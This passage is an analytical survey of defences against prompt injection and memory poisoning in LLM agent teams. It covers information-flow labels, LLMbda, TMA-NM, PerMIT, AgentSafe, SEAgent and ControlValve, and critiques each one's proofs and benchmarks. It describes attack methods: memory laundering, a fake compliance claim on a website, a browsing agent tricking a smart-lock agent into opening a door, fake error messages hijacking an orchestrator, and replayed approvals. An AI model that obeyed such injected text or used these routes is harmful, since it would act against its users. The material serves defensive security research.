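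Separate secrecy and integrity labels allow more flows. The employee's request is public and trusted, so it can go to any agent. But the integrity rule prevents web pages from flowing into the database, and the secrecy rule prevents the database from flowing to the web. Correcting addresses from suppliers' websites requires web data to enter the database, so practical systems need two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification lowers the secrecy label of a piece of data, and endorsement raises its integrity label. An attacker who can trigger an endorsement does not need to break any other rule, so much of a formal defence's value depends on who can endorse what.

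### Noninterference and the spread of labels

Bell and LaPadula's rules and Biba's rules check individual reads and writes. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a condition on the behaviour of a whole system, called noninterference. In its secrecy form, changing the secret inputs must not change any public output. For integrity, one holds the trusted inputs fixed and changes the untrusted ones. If T(*r*, *w*) stands for the trusted outputs that a system produces from the employee's request *r* and a web page *w*, noninterference requires

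T(*r*, *w*) = T(*r*, *w′*) for every pair of pages *w* and *w′*.

This condition also rules out influence that does not show up in any single copying step. Suppose a program sets a variable "approved" to true, then changes it to false if a web page lacks a certain phrase. A monitor is flawed if it marks the variable as untrusted only when the program changes it. An attacker can then put the phrase in the page to prevent the change, so "approved" stays true and keeps its trusted label even though the page determined the outcome. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the secrecy version of this flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks labels through programs written by a model.

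In an ordinary program, a monitor can track which variables affect which others. It cannot do this in a language model, because any word in the context may affect any word of the output. Under Denning's rule for combined inputs, the output must therefore take the lowest integrity in the context, so one untrusted page among a hundred trusted documents reduces the output's integrity to 0.

Early secrecy systems had the same problem in the other direction. Under the high-water mark policy, which Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, a user who checked a word in an unclassified dictionary while writing a secret report made the dictionary secret. Over time, everything drifted towards the highest level. In the supplier system, a Supervisor that could read shared memory would drop to integrity 0 after reading its first web-based summary. All its later assignments would also have integrity 0, so the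 Executor could no longer act on them.

A designer can limit this drift by keeping untrusted text out of most contexts or by endorsing selected results. Both options need support from the software that runs the agents.

### LLMbda, a language with labels built in

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every step of execution passes the labels on. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions used in programming-language theory. In the examples, each label is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret, so the four possible labels track trust and secrecy separately.

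| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| send | adds a prompt to the current conversation with the model |
| recv | samples the model's response, parses it as code and runs it |
| fork | runs an expression in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy |
| clear | empties the conversation |
| label | attaches a label to a value |
| test | checks whether a value's label permits a given flow, and returns true or false |
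| assert | stops the program unless the label permits the flow |
| endorse | removes the untrusted mark from a value but keeps its secrecy label |

A conversation's label combines the labels of all messages sent in it. If the model writes code after reading an untrusted page, the code runs under the untrusted label, and everything it computes carries that label too. To get a supplier's address from an untrusted page safely, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, and ask the model there for the address. The main conversation never contains the page, so it stays trusted. The address is still labelled untrusted (U), so a database tool that asserts that its arguments are trusted will stop the program unless the program endorses the address first.

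Garby and colleagues prove that every program without endorsement satisfies a form of noninterference. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, they compare probabilities of outcomes, and they let untrusted input affect whether a program finishes at all. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities of a trusted outcome *q* with two different web pages. The totals may fall below 1, because some runs stall or break a rule. According to the theorem, a single function ω exists, with a total of at most 1, such that

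μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν are identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two programs' probabilities of not finishing. For example, if 10% of runs don't finish for one page and 20% don't finish for the other, the distance is at most 15 percentage points. The theorem doesn't protect availability, so an attacker can still make an agent stall.

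The proof holds whether or not the language model is honest, and however the parser treats its responses. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, verified it. The theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the language model when an agent runs, which removes a common gap between a proof and the software it describes. The guarantees still depend on trusting the code for the network call, the labels that developers give to data sources, and the checks they build into each tool. Garby and colleagues also treat all tools and data sources as part of the program, so their formal model would not cover a real bank's systems.

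An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that attacks tool-using agents with prompt injections. The runs covered all 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and nine attacks, each repeated three times with each of three models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5). The agent writes its whole plan as code and practises on an artificial account before it reads any outside data.

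Planning before reading probably explains more of the result than the labels do. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that never appears in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, where the plan could have helped the attacker, the agent resisted the attack in 421 of 423 runs. CaMeL, which also plans before it reads, resisted the attack in 617 of 622 completed runs with its policy checks switched off. These attacks left little for label checks to stop, so the benchmark is weak evidence about how much the checks contribute.

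Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a fraudulent payment request. The plan endorsed the contents, as the task required. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from the language, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer attack-free runs. With Qwen3.7-plus it completed 30 of 48 instead of 36, and with MiMo-v2.5 it completed 26 instead of 31. The margins of error are about 20 percentage points, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

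Endorsement also limits what the proof covers. For programs that use it, a second theorem still guarantees secrecy, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses, but it does not guarantee integrity and so does not rule out fraudulent payments. The language does not prevent a plan from endorsing too much, although the agent chooses its endorsements before reading anything an attacker wrote.

### Three ways to launder a memory

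LLMbda's theorems concern a single run of a program. A memory outlives the run, and a label protects later sessions only if it survives storage and rewriting. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a paper from June, distinguishes three ways in which an entry can lose its untrusted origin:

- Self-summarization: the agent rewrites a web page in its own words, and the note looks like the agent's own.
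- Trusted-tool echo: a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied. For example, the company's own ticket system might return a message from a supplier.
- Manufactured corroboration: the attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it appears to have independent support.

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an entry's authority. Formally, a defence D assigns each entry *x* one of three authority levels, untrusted < agent < trusted. D is malleable if some sequence τ of laundering steps gives D(τ(*x*)) > D(*x*) for some entry *x*.

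Louck's own defence, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), fixes an entry's authority by its origin at the moment of writing. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform, and outside content has no authority to act. Anything derived from outside content keeps the untrusted label. Since the software cannot see inside a tool, it treats a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted. When the agent proposes an important action, fixed code checks the value that matters, such as a payee or an address:

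1. If no untrusted memory entry suggested the value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted principals confirm the value, allow it.
3. If the user has freshly authorised this exact action, use up the authorisation and allow it.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Two principals count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common data source. For a supplier's new address, the two principals might be the company's registry and the supplier's bank. If both confirm the address, the Executor can make the change. The deletion proposed on the website would not be confirmed in this way. TMA-NM also records every decision in a tamper-evident log, which makes later alterations detectable but does not block any action.

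### What TMA-NM's theorems establish

Louck described the memory system in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as sequences of states, and had a program called TLC examine every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming principals. It yields three results, conventionally numbered T1 to T3:

- T1: a defence that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation record that rewriting can alter, is malleable and lets an attack through. TLC found a path of three steps: write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it, act on it.
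- T2: if the system does not bind the origin when it writes the entry, an attack gets through.
- T3: if authority depends on origin and rises only through two independent trusted principals or a fresh authorisation by the user, no attack succeeds in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

The results follow closely from how the model defines its parts. Paraphrasing changes an entry's content and derivation record, which the failing defences rely on, but not its origin, which TMA-NM uses. The model also permits an action exactly when the security condition holds, so T3 comes close to restating the design. T1 is a useful warning about derivation records that a summary can break, as can happen in MemLineage, a defence that traces entries to their sources. It does not rule out records that survive summarising. Louck accepts this, but regards any system with such records as a version of TMA-NM. T2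 shows that TMA-NM fails without early binding, not that every design needs it.

To go beyond three slots, Louck used TLC to check that no single step from any safe state of the small model leads to an unsafe one. Louck then argues by hand that this holds for any number of slots or sessions. The argument is plausible, but there is no fully mechanical proof yet for memories of any size. The model files are public, so others can rerun the TLC check.

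All three theorems assume that the software correctly labels every entry by the channel it arrived through and tracks what each entry derives from. If an agent assembles a bank account number in its context from several harmless-looking fragments, the software may not label the result as untrusted. As a remedy, Louck proposes unforgeable tokens that travel with each value, but leaves them to future work. The model also excludes memory shared by several agents, so the theorems would apply to the Researcher's own later sessions but not to the Validator's reading of the Researcher's summary, unless one system labelled both agents' entries.

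### TMA-NM's benchmark

The accompanying benchmark compares TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its scenarios cover twelve fields, including payroll and healthcare, and involve actions such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. An attack counts as successful if the attacker's action is carried out.

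| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, average of three channels | Legitimate actions allowed when trusted sources confirm them | Legitimate actions carried out without any confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control that assumes clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
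| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 68% is also the rate with no defence, so trust scores did not reduce laundering. Without a defence, the three channels succeeded in 74%, 68% and 61% of runs. The 47% average would result if derivation records stopped every case of manufactured corroboration and no case of the other two, since (74 + 68 + 0)/3 is about 47%.

Such clean results are possible because Louck wrote a decision rule to represent each class of rival defence instead of testing the published systems. The information-flow rule, modelled on CaMeL and the similar system FIDES, treats all stored memory as trusted and so behaves exactly as if there were no defence. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *PerMIT* that this configuration does not show how every deployment of those systems would perform. The benchmark therefore illustrates the theorems well but provides less evidence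 about the products and prototypes that the rows represent.

Louck also tested some stricter versions. A derivation rule that refuses whenever the origin is unclear cut the success rate of self-summarization attacks from 78% to 0% on three models. However, trusted-tool echo attacks still succeeded in 74% of runs, and the rule blocked all legitimate actions of unclear origin. Louck also had each agent's own model score memories for maliciousness. At the strictest tested setting that blocked no legitimate action, this check let 25.9% of laundering attacks through, and it stopped all of them only when it blocked every action. These tests support T1's practical message better than the main comparison does.

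TMA-NM's record of zero successful attacks is more convincing for attacks that Louck did not design. In reproductions of four published memory attacks, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 38.2% of runs, while agents with TMA-NM did so in none of 1,152. No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 96 runs on Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores, where half the attacks on undefended agents succeeded. However, one supporting study traced values by matching text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this tracing by disguising the values.

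The 100% figure for legitimate actions applies only when two trusted sources confirm the value. Otherwise, the user has to approve the action. In the supplier example, the employee might have to confirm every address that is not yet in the company's registry. The design's convenience depends on how often two independent sources exist in practice, which is unknown. When Louck disabled confirmation by trusted sources in a separate test, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

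### PerMIT: hiding memory until someone approves it

TMA-NM restricts what an agent may do with an untrusted memory but lets the agent read it, so a false entry can still distort the agent's answers, a problem Louck leaves out of scope. In PerMIT, a design from Stony Brook University and AWS AI Labs, the main agent cannot read untrusted memory. It instead receives an opaque handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted entries. When the main agent tries to use a value behind a handle, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and either a person or another model decides whether to allow it.

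Suppose the Researcher's web pages contain both the supplier's new address and the false claim about the compliance department. In PerMIT, the main agent would see neither. It would request the supplier's address, receive a handle, and pass the handle to the database tool. Before the tool acted on it, the gate would show the employee what the handle contains. If the reader had extracted the false claim instead of the address, the employee would see that claim.

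Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. Action Integrity means that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user has approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity is a form of noninterference. Take two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same typed input, the same random choices and any difference in untrusted content. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and B the agent's observable behaviour. Then

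DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

An attacker can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something that appears in this record. Attacks are therefore visible in principle, but a person still has to notice them. Previews can contain the attacker's text, and an approved value can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

Both proofs assume that the software labels data by its source, never alters stored entries, and displays values faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that each approval reflects what the user intends. Reasoning Integrity does not need that assumption, because it compares two runs with identical decisions, good or bad. Neither proof covers timing leaks or a compromise of the software that enforces the rules.

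Lean 4 has checked both theorems for a single user and interactions of any length, whereas TLC checked only a small model. Some extensions, including the full treatment of batch approvals, rest on proofs that no program has checked. Until the paper is published, Jiang and colleagues share the Lean files only on request, which makes outside scrutiny harder. Unlike LLMbda's theorems, theirs are about a model of the software, so a programming error in a deployed version could break the guarantee even if the proof is correct.

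In tests with Trojan Hippo, an attack that hides an instruction in memory to steal data in a later session, a language model often took the user's place at the gate. No attack succeeded with any of the three models tried. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because a model could approve a malicious value, which would violate the assumption about intent. With a gate that approved everything, which is a better test of the structure itself, attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across four agent models, compared with 0% to 80% for an undefended agent with ordinary document retrieval. The two systems also search memory differently, so the gate and the handles may not account for the whole gap.

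Jiang and colleagues extend PerMIT to memories that many users share. An entry that collects enough approvals from different users moves to a shared tier, where it is available to everyone without further checks. They calculate that a malicious entry would pass in at most 0.9% of attempts under one set of assumptions about how often reviewers catch it. In a test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted injections reached the shared tier, but 12 attempts are too few to establish a low rate. This extension is the part of PerMIT that most resembles a multi-agent system, but its proofs have not been checked in Lean.

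### Harmful actions that the rules permit

Labels and approvals record where a value came from and who accepted it, not whether it is true. The fraudulent payment file that defeated the LLMbda agent also worked against CaMeL in its original evaluation, though CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases. When a user tells an agent to follow a document containing an attacker's text, the user's authority covers the action the attacker wants. Garby and colleagues conclude that such attacks show a limit of information-flow control, because stopping them requires judging what the document means.

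Trusted sources can also be wrong. Louck tested TMA-NM on three models with compromised principals. Under a threshold of two, one compromised source never succeeded, but two independent ones raised the attack success rate to 67%. A threshold of three brought it back to 0%. When two sources secretly shared a data supplier, the rate was also 67% if the software counted them separately, and 0% if it recognised the connection. An administrator who registers two such sources as independent would remove that protection without breaking any rule of the formal model.

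PerMIT has a different weakness. An approval covers a value and a tool but not the purpose, the time or the other arguments, so it can outlast the situation in which the user gave it. Suppose the employee approves a record number on Monday for an address correction, and on Tuesday approves the command "delete" for another record in the same database tool. The agent could then combine the command with Monday's record number and delete that record without a new approval. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation prevents this by covering the whole action, but the user has to approve each such action separately.

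## Simulated agent teams: permission levels and rules on who may instruct whom

Formal models rank agents and data, but they do not show how a team of language models behaves under those ranks. Mao and colleagues tested AgentSafe, their defence based on security levels, on simulated teams in conversations of up to 50 turns. Two other designs, SEAgent and ControlValve, replace ranks with rules about paths, such as which agents may call each other and which chains of calls may end in a sensitive tool.

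### How AgentSafe handles a message

AgentSafe has two components. ThreatSieve decides whether a message may pass from one agent to another, and HierarCache decides where the recipient stores it.

ThreatSieve first compares levels. If ℓ(*v*) is the level of agent *v*, a message from *vᵢ* to *vⱼ* may pass only if

ℓ(*vᵢ*) ≥ ℓ(*vⱼ*).

Agents can write to their equals and subordinates but not to their superiors, much as in Biba's integrity model. A separate condition, as in Bell and LaPadula's model, protects secrets by allowing information of level *i* to reach only agents of level *i* or higher.

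ThreatSieve then checks identities. A language model extracts every identity that appears in the message, and a further check compares each one with the sender's real identity. The check M*ₖ* gives 1 if identity *k* is genuine and 0 if it is false. The message passes only if

M₁ × M₂ × … × M*ₙ* = 1,

so a single false identity is enough for rejection.

HierarCache divides an agent's memory into one compartment per security level, plus a "junk" compartment for irrelevant or harmful material. It files a message *m* of level ℓ in the matching compartment only if

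ℓ(*vᵢ*) ≥ ℓ and D(*m*) = 1.

The function D compares the message with a library of criteria written in ordinary language. D(*m*) is 1 only if Sim(*m*, *cₖ*) > θ for every criterion *cₖ*, where Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, for example by comparing their embeddings, and θ is a fixed threshold. All other messages go to junk. A language model periodically re-inspects the stored messages and moves any it judges false to junk.

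Suppose the company in the supplier example gives the Supervisor level 3, the Validator and Executor level 2, and the Researcher level 1. The Researcher reports to the Validator that the compliance department has approved a deletion. ThreatSieve rejects the report because 1 is less than 2, but for the same reason it would reject every genuine address. The Researcher therefore needs level 2 as well, and the false claim then goes through these steps:

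1. **Levels.** Since 2 ≥ 2, the message passes.
2. **Identities.** The model extracts "compliance department". The sender is the Researcher, so the check should give 0 and ThreatSieve should reject the message. If the website had said only that someone had already approved the deletion, there would be no identity to check, and the message would pass.
3. **Storage.** Suppose the reworded message has level 1, θ is 0.7, and the two criteria are that a message concerns supplier records and that it proposes a change. With similarities of 0.82 and 0.76, HierarCache files the message at level 1. With 0.82 and 0.64, it would send the message to junk.
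4. **Re-inspection.** The claim stays in memory unless the model later recognises it as false.

Comparing ranks is exact, but it has little effect here because the Researcher and the Validator have to share a rank. The other steps depend on how well software interprets text.

### Four attacks over 50 turns

Mao and colleagues created two synthetic datasets. RIOH (Relationship and Information of Human) describes invented people and sorts their private information by who may know it: family, friends, colleagues or strangers. For example, one person's family knows about his mother's illness, while his colleagues know only about possible layoffs. WCEI (Whole Company Employee Information) does the same for employees, but the groups are managers, close colleagues, colleagues and external partners. In both datasets, access depends on the relationship between two people, whereas the formulas compare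 levels assigned to each agent, so it is unclear how they apply to two people who are simply colleagues.

Each main test used six ordinary agents and one hostile agent, which carried out four attacks:

- **Leakage through an intermediary:** the attacker asks one agent for private information about another.
- **Authorization mixup:** the attacker combines harmless and sensitive topics in one request, hoping to get an answer to both.
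- **Information interference:** the attacker floods an agent's memory with false or irrelevant statements.
- **Identity manipulation:** the attacker impersonates a trusted agent until the target confuses the two.

The defence rate is the share of attacks that failed. The table shows how it changed between turn 5 and turn 50.

| Attack | RIOH, AgentSafe | RIOH, undefended | WCEI, AgentSafe | WCEI, undefended |
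|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage through an intermediary | 80.67% → 55.20% | 34.24% → 27.85% | 81.08% → 59.51% | 25.51% → 21.66% |
| Authorization mixup | 85.93% → 82.50% | 50.32% → 55.00% | 88.25% → 82.50% | 52.52% → 45.99% |
| Information interference | 96.88% → 88.51% | 26.88% → 14.38% | 87.62% → 59.36% | 29.56% → 18.13% |
| Identity manipulation | 77.48% → 45.83% | 30.91% → 23.13% | 71.72% → 43.75% | 23.52% → 21.25% |

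The AgentSafe abstract reports defence rates "above 80%". Six of the eight results exceed that at turn 5, but only three do at turn 50, when the average is about 65%. As an example of lasting protection against topology-based attacks, Mao and colleagues' introduction cites a defence rate that fell only from 85.93% to 82.50%. Both figures come from a single attack, authorization mixup, on RIOH, and undefended agents already resisted that attack about half the time.

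AgentSafe still helped considerably, since the average without it at turn 50 was about 28%. But the later turns matter more for security, because a hostile agent inside a team can keep trying. By turn 50, impersonation succeeded more than half the time even with AgentSafe on.

Any system of ranks has difficulty preventing leaks through an intermediary, because the intermediary may be allowed both to know the secret and to talk to the attacker. The system therefore has to check what an answer reveals. *DelegateGuard* cites similar evidence from OMNI-LEAK, a study suggesting that access control alone may not prevent leaks between agents.

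### Problems with similarity scores

Several of the supporting tests measure success by how similar an agent's output is to the original information. In one, teams of four to ten agents were arranged in chains, cycles, binary trees and complete graphs. AgentSafe lowered the similarity to the private information in all 28 combinations of size and structure, by between 2 and 38 points on a 100-point scale. A lower score does not show that the information stayed private, because an answer can avoid most of the original wording and still reveal the key fact.

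An answer can also score highly without revealing anything. In a case study, an agent called Alice asks William about a dispute over credit for a project, and her question already repeats half of the secret she is supposed to extract. If William had repeated the question, his reply would have closely resembled the secret, but Alice would have learned nothing.

The results of the scale test are also hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues explain that a low similarity rate means success against leakage, while a high one means success against memory attacks. Yet they report the same range, 0.68 to 0.85, for both kinds of attack as evidence that AgentSafe remains effective with more agents. The range may show that performance is stable, but it cannot indicate success against both.

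Mao and colleagues report that AgentSafe cut the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 60% under topology-based attacks and 75% under memory-based ones. They attribute the reduction to the removal of useless or harmful text, but wrongly discarding legitimate messages would also lower the count. None of the paper's four research questions concerns such errors.

### How much of AgentSafe is structural

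In an appendix, Mao and colleagues test each component alone. These are the average defence rates over turns 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50:

| Configuration | Topology-based attacks | Memory-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23% | 19% |
| ThreatSieve only | 50% | 46% |
| HierarCache only | 32% | 80% |
| Both | 62% | 90% |

ThreatSieve contributes more against leaks and HierarCache more against false memories, as their designs would suggest. Mao and colleagues offer little evidence for their claim that the two work synergistically. Against topology-based attacks, the joint gain is 40 percentage points, while the separate gains add up to about 37. Against memory-based attacks, the joint gain is smaller than the sum. The ablation probably left out impersonation, the attack that AgentSafe handled worst, because its results for the full system almost exactly match those for leakage through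 an intermediary and information interference on RIOH.

The ablation does not show how much protection the structure alone provides, because it removes whole components, and each component mixes code with language processing. ThreatSieve combines a numerical comparison of levels with a model that looks for identities. HierarCache combines separate compartments with a similarity filter and a model that re-inspects memory. Measuring the structure's contribution would require keeping the levels and compartments while switching off everything that interprets text.

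Only re-inspection was tested separately. Under memory-based attacks, it raised the defence rate by 5 to 12 percentage points, from an average of 85% to 92%. The gain is useful, but it comes from a linguistic-layer defence. The prompt for re-inspection also includes the contents of junk memory, so a rejected message can still reach the model that decides what counts as junk, and an attacker could try to write messages aimed at that model. The similarity filter has a different weakness. A request for private data may share most of its vocabulary with a criterion that forbids such requests, and so score as a close match.

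This "structural" defence therefore relies partly on interpreting language, and its guarantees are weaker than the formulas suggest. The formulas give definite answers once the software has the right identities and levels, but a model can introduce errors earlier, when it reads the message. *FAVA* (2026), a system that checks permissions with a logic solver, has the same limit, since its guarantee covers the permission graph but not the extraction of facts from natural language.

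Mao and colleagues also used old models (Llama 3.2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). Newer models might recognise impersonation more reliably, which could raise the rates both with and without AgentSafe, so the size of its advantage today is unknown. Mao and colleagues say the system still needs trials in real settings, where the boundaries between security levels are less clear.

### SEAgent: rules about the path to a tool

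*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. Software usually cannot determine that minimum in advance, so the paper's defence, SEAgent, looks for suspicious paths between information sources and tools.

SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which means that the system enforces rules that the agents cannot waive. The rules are attribute-based: they refer to properties such as "high sensitivity" instead of naming every agent and tool. A new tool then needs labels but not necessarily a new rule. Each tool has five labels:

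- what it acts on (local, external or physical resources)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is personal
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered

Agents have an integrity label, and document databases have labels for integrity and privacy.

While the agents work, SEAgent draws a directed graph of the flow of information. A message adds an edge from sender to recipient, a tool call adds an edge from agent to tool, and the result adds an edge back. Before a tool runs, the software compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific. The first rule that matches decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests, all of which deny the call:

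| Threat | Where the path starts | Where it may not end |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool output | an external tool with unfiltered output | a tool that writes or executes, of moderate or high sensitivity |
| Theft of data by email | a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data | the tool that sends email |
| Poisoned documents | an unfiltered database | any tool above low sensitivity |
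| Untrusted agents and confused deputies | an unfiltered agent | any tool above low sensitivity |

The last rule addresses the attack most specific to agent teams. In a demonstration, the user installs a web-browsing agent from an outside source. Before every search, its hidden instructions make it ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The browsing agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent has access and obeys the request. Ji and colleagues carried out the attack on AIOS-AutoGen and showed that standard AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT were also vulnerable.

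With SEAgent, the browsing agent is labelled unfiltered and the unlocking tool highly sensitive. The graph contains the path

browsing agent → smart-lock agent → unlocking tool,

so the software refuses the call. It does not need to interpret the message, because the decision depends only on the labels and the path.

The rule covers one kind of confused deputy, but not the kind defined in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), where the agent may access a resource that the user may not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the salary database asks for a list of everyone's pay from an agent that has access. SEAgent keeps each user's history separate, but its rule language has labels only for agents, tools and databases, so a rule cannot bar this employee from seeing salaries. Another component would have to check the employee's permissions.

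### What SEAgent's tests cover

With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases without a defence and in 0.82% with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs tools in separate compartments. Ji and colleagues also adapted InjecAgent to plant instructions in retrieved documents. These attacks succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases on an undefended agent and in none with SEAgent.

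These tests assume correct labels, and Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these categories of attack in mind. The zeros show that the rules work as intended on known patterns. They are weaker evidence about harmful paths that no rule describes, because SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, refusing access unless a rule grants it.

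The published matching algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length, and a wildcard in the rule seems to stand for one node. If so, the last rule would catch an untrusted agent that acts through one intermediary, but not through two. However, Ji and colleagues say that wildcards cover indirect paths, and their example of a text message that passes through two agents requires this broader reading. The software may therefore be more general than the algorithm suggests, but their test of the confused deputy involved only one intermediary.

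Shared memory creates another gap. The graph has an edge from a database to the agent that reads it, but the definition includes no edge from an agent to a database it changes. If the Researcher stores a summary of the web page and the Validator reads it, the graph can lose the summary's connection to the page. SEAgent then judges the summary only by the database's fixed label. If the label is "trusted", SEAgent treats the web page's claim as trusted, and if it is "unfiltered", no agent can use anything in memory to change a supplier's record.

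Ji and colleagues measured false positives on API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks. SEAgent blocked no legitimate tasks that required one or two tools and 5.13% of those that required three or more. IsolateGPT blocked 5.26% of tasks that required one tool, 18.31% of those that required two and 5.88% of those that required three or more. Both of SEAgent's false positives occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that label would reopen a route for attackers.

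The supplier task has the same structure as these two cases, so SEAgent's first rule, like Biba's rules, would block every correction if the graph recorded the whole path. The rate on API-Bank may therefore be low mainly because few of its tasks use outside text to change something important. Ji and colleagues also measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so no single test measures how many tasks SEAgent completes while it stops attacks.

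SEAgent's memory component reduced performance more visibly. SEAgent clears the agents' context after every round, and a language model selects which earlier entries to restore. With this component on, 50.00% of tool calls in two-tool tasks were correct, compared with 74.39% for an undefended agent. Across all tasks, the difference was smaller (68.29% versus 72.97%).

The evidence on teams is weaker than the evidence on single agents. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy attack only in a case study. They also ran teams of nine agents on travel tasks and teams of five on mortgage tasks. SEAgent's overall success rate was 74.24% on the travel tasks, compared with 71.97% for the baseline, and 63.11% on the mortgage tasks, compared with 52.46%. But a language model simulated the tools in these tasks, and Ji and colleagues neither labelled the tools nor enforced the rules. The results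 therefore reflect SEAgent's memory management and do not measure how often its rules would block legitimate teamwork.

Rules that apply to whole tool calls are also coarse. In the supplier task, web text should be allowed to supply the new address but not to choose the operation or the record. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a defence that checks the origin of each argument separately. In diagnostic scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted data, PACT completed every legitimate task and blocked every attack, while defences that judged whole calls failed at one or the other. These scenarios isolated the mechanism, so the perfect score does not predict performance on ordinary tasks.

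### ControlValve: which agent may call which

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2025) shows that attackers can evade defences that use a language model to check whether each step serves the user's goal, even when the model is advanced. The paper proposes ControlValve, a defence that generates a graph of permitted calls between agents and blocks any call outside it. Each permitted call must also satisfy a contextual rule, which a language model writes without worked examples.

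The graph targets the attack that Triedman and colleagues described, in which a fake error message persuades the orchestrator to run an attacker's code. They define the attack as a change to the rest of the action trace, the sequence of steps that follows once an agent has read the malicious content. If the user only asks to see a file, the permitted sequence might be

orchestrator → file reader → orchestrator.

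After the fake error, the orchestrator tries to call the code executor. The graph has no edge for that call, so ControlValve blocks it, however convincing the error message is. This works only if the malicious file cannot influence the graph.

If the user asks the team to download a dataset and analyse it, the graph must include the code executor. The hijacked sequence can then look the same as the legitimate one, so distinguishing them depends on the contextual rule. In the supplier attack, too, the Supervisor, Researcher, Validator and Executor all act in the usual order, and only a rule such as "change addresses, never delete records" distinguishes the attack from the task.

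Orchestrators are useful because they can change their plans, and false positives would occur when the graph blocks a legitimate change. For example, a file might need conversion before the reader can open it, and the graph might not include the agent that converts files. A larger graph would block fewer of these changes but leave more routes open to an attacker.

A designer can check a graph before the agents run. *Agentproof* (2026) translates a rule about the order of steps into a finite automaton, a simple machine that records how much of the rule a sequence has satisfied. It then checks every path in the graph against the automaton. For the supplier system, it could confirm that every path to the Executor passes through the Validator. The guarantee may lapse if a framework adds agents or changes their connections during a run, so the designer has to repeat the check after each change.

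Enforcement also depends on whether a control can inspect the agents' calls. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act and analyses which of them a control can inspect from different positions. A control inside the agent software checks delegation to a sub-agent only if the sub-agent sends its tool calls through the same component or inherits the same settings. Otherwise, the sub-agent's actions can bypass the rules. This conclusion comes from analysing the designs; the experiments covered four of the 15 routes, and delegation was not among them.

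### Who writes the rules

AgentSafe needs a person to choose levels and criteria, SEAgent needs labels and rules, and ControlValve uses a language model to write rules for the task. The work grows with the team, since *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way connections, or 12 for the four supplier agents and 72 for a team of nine. Attributes reduce the number of rules but require many labels. For example, the 80 tools in InjecAgent would need 400 labels at five per tool.

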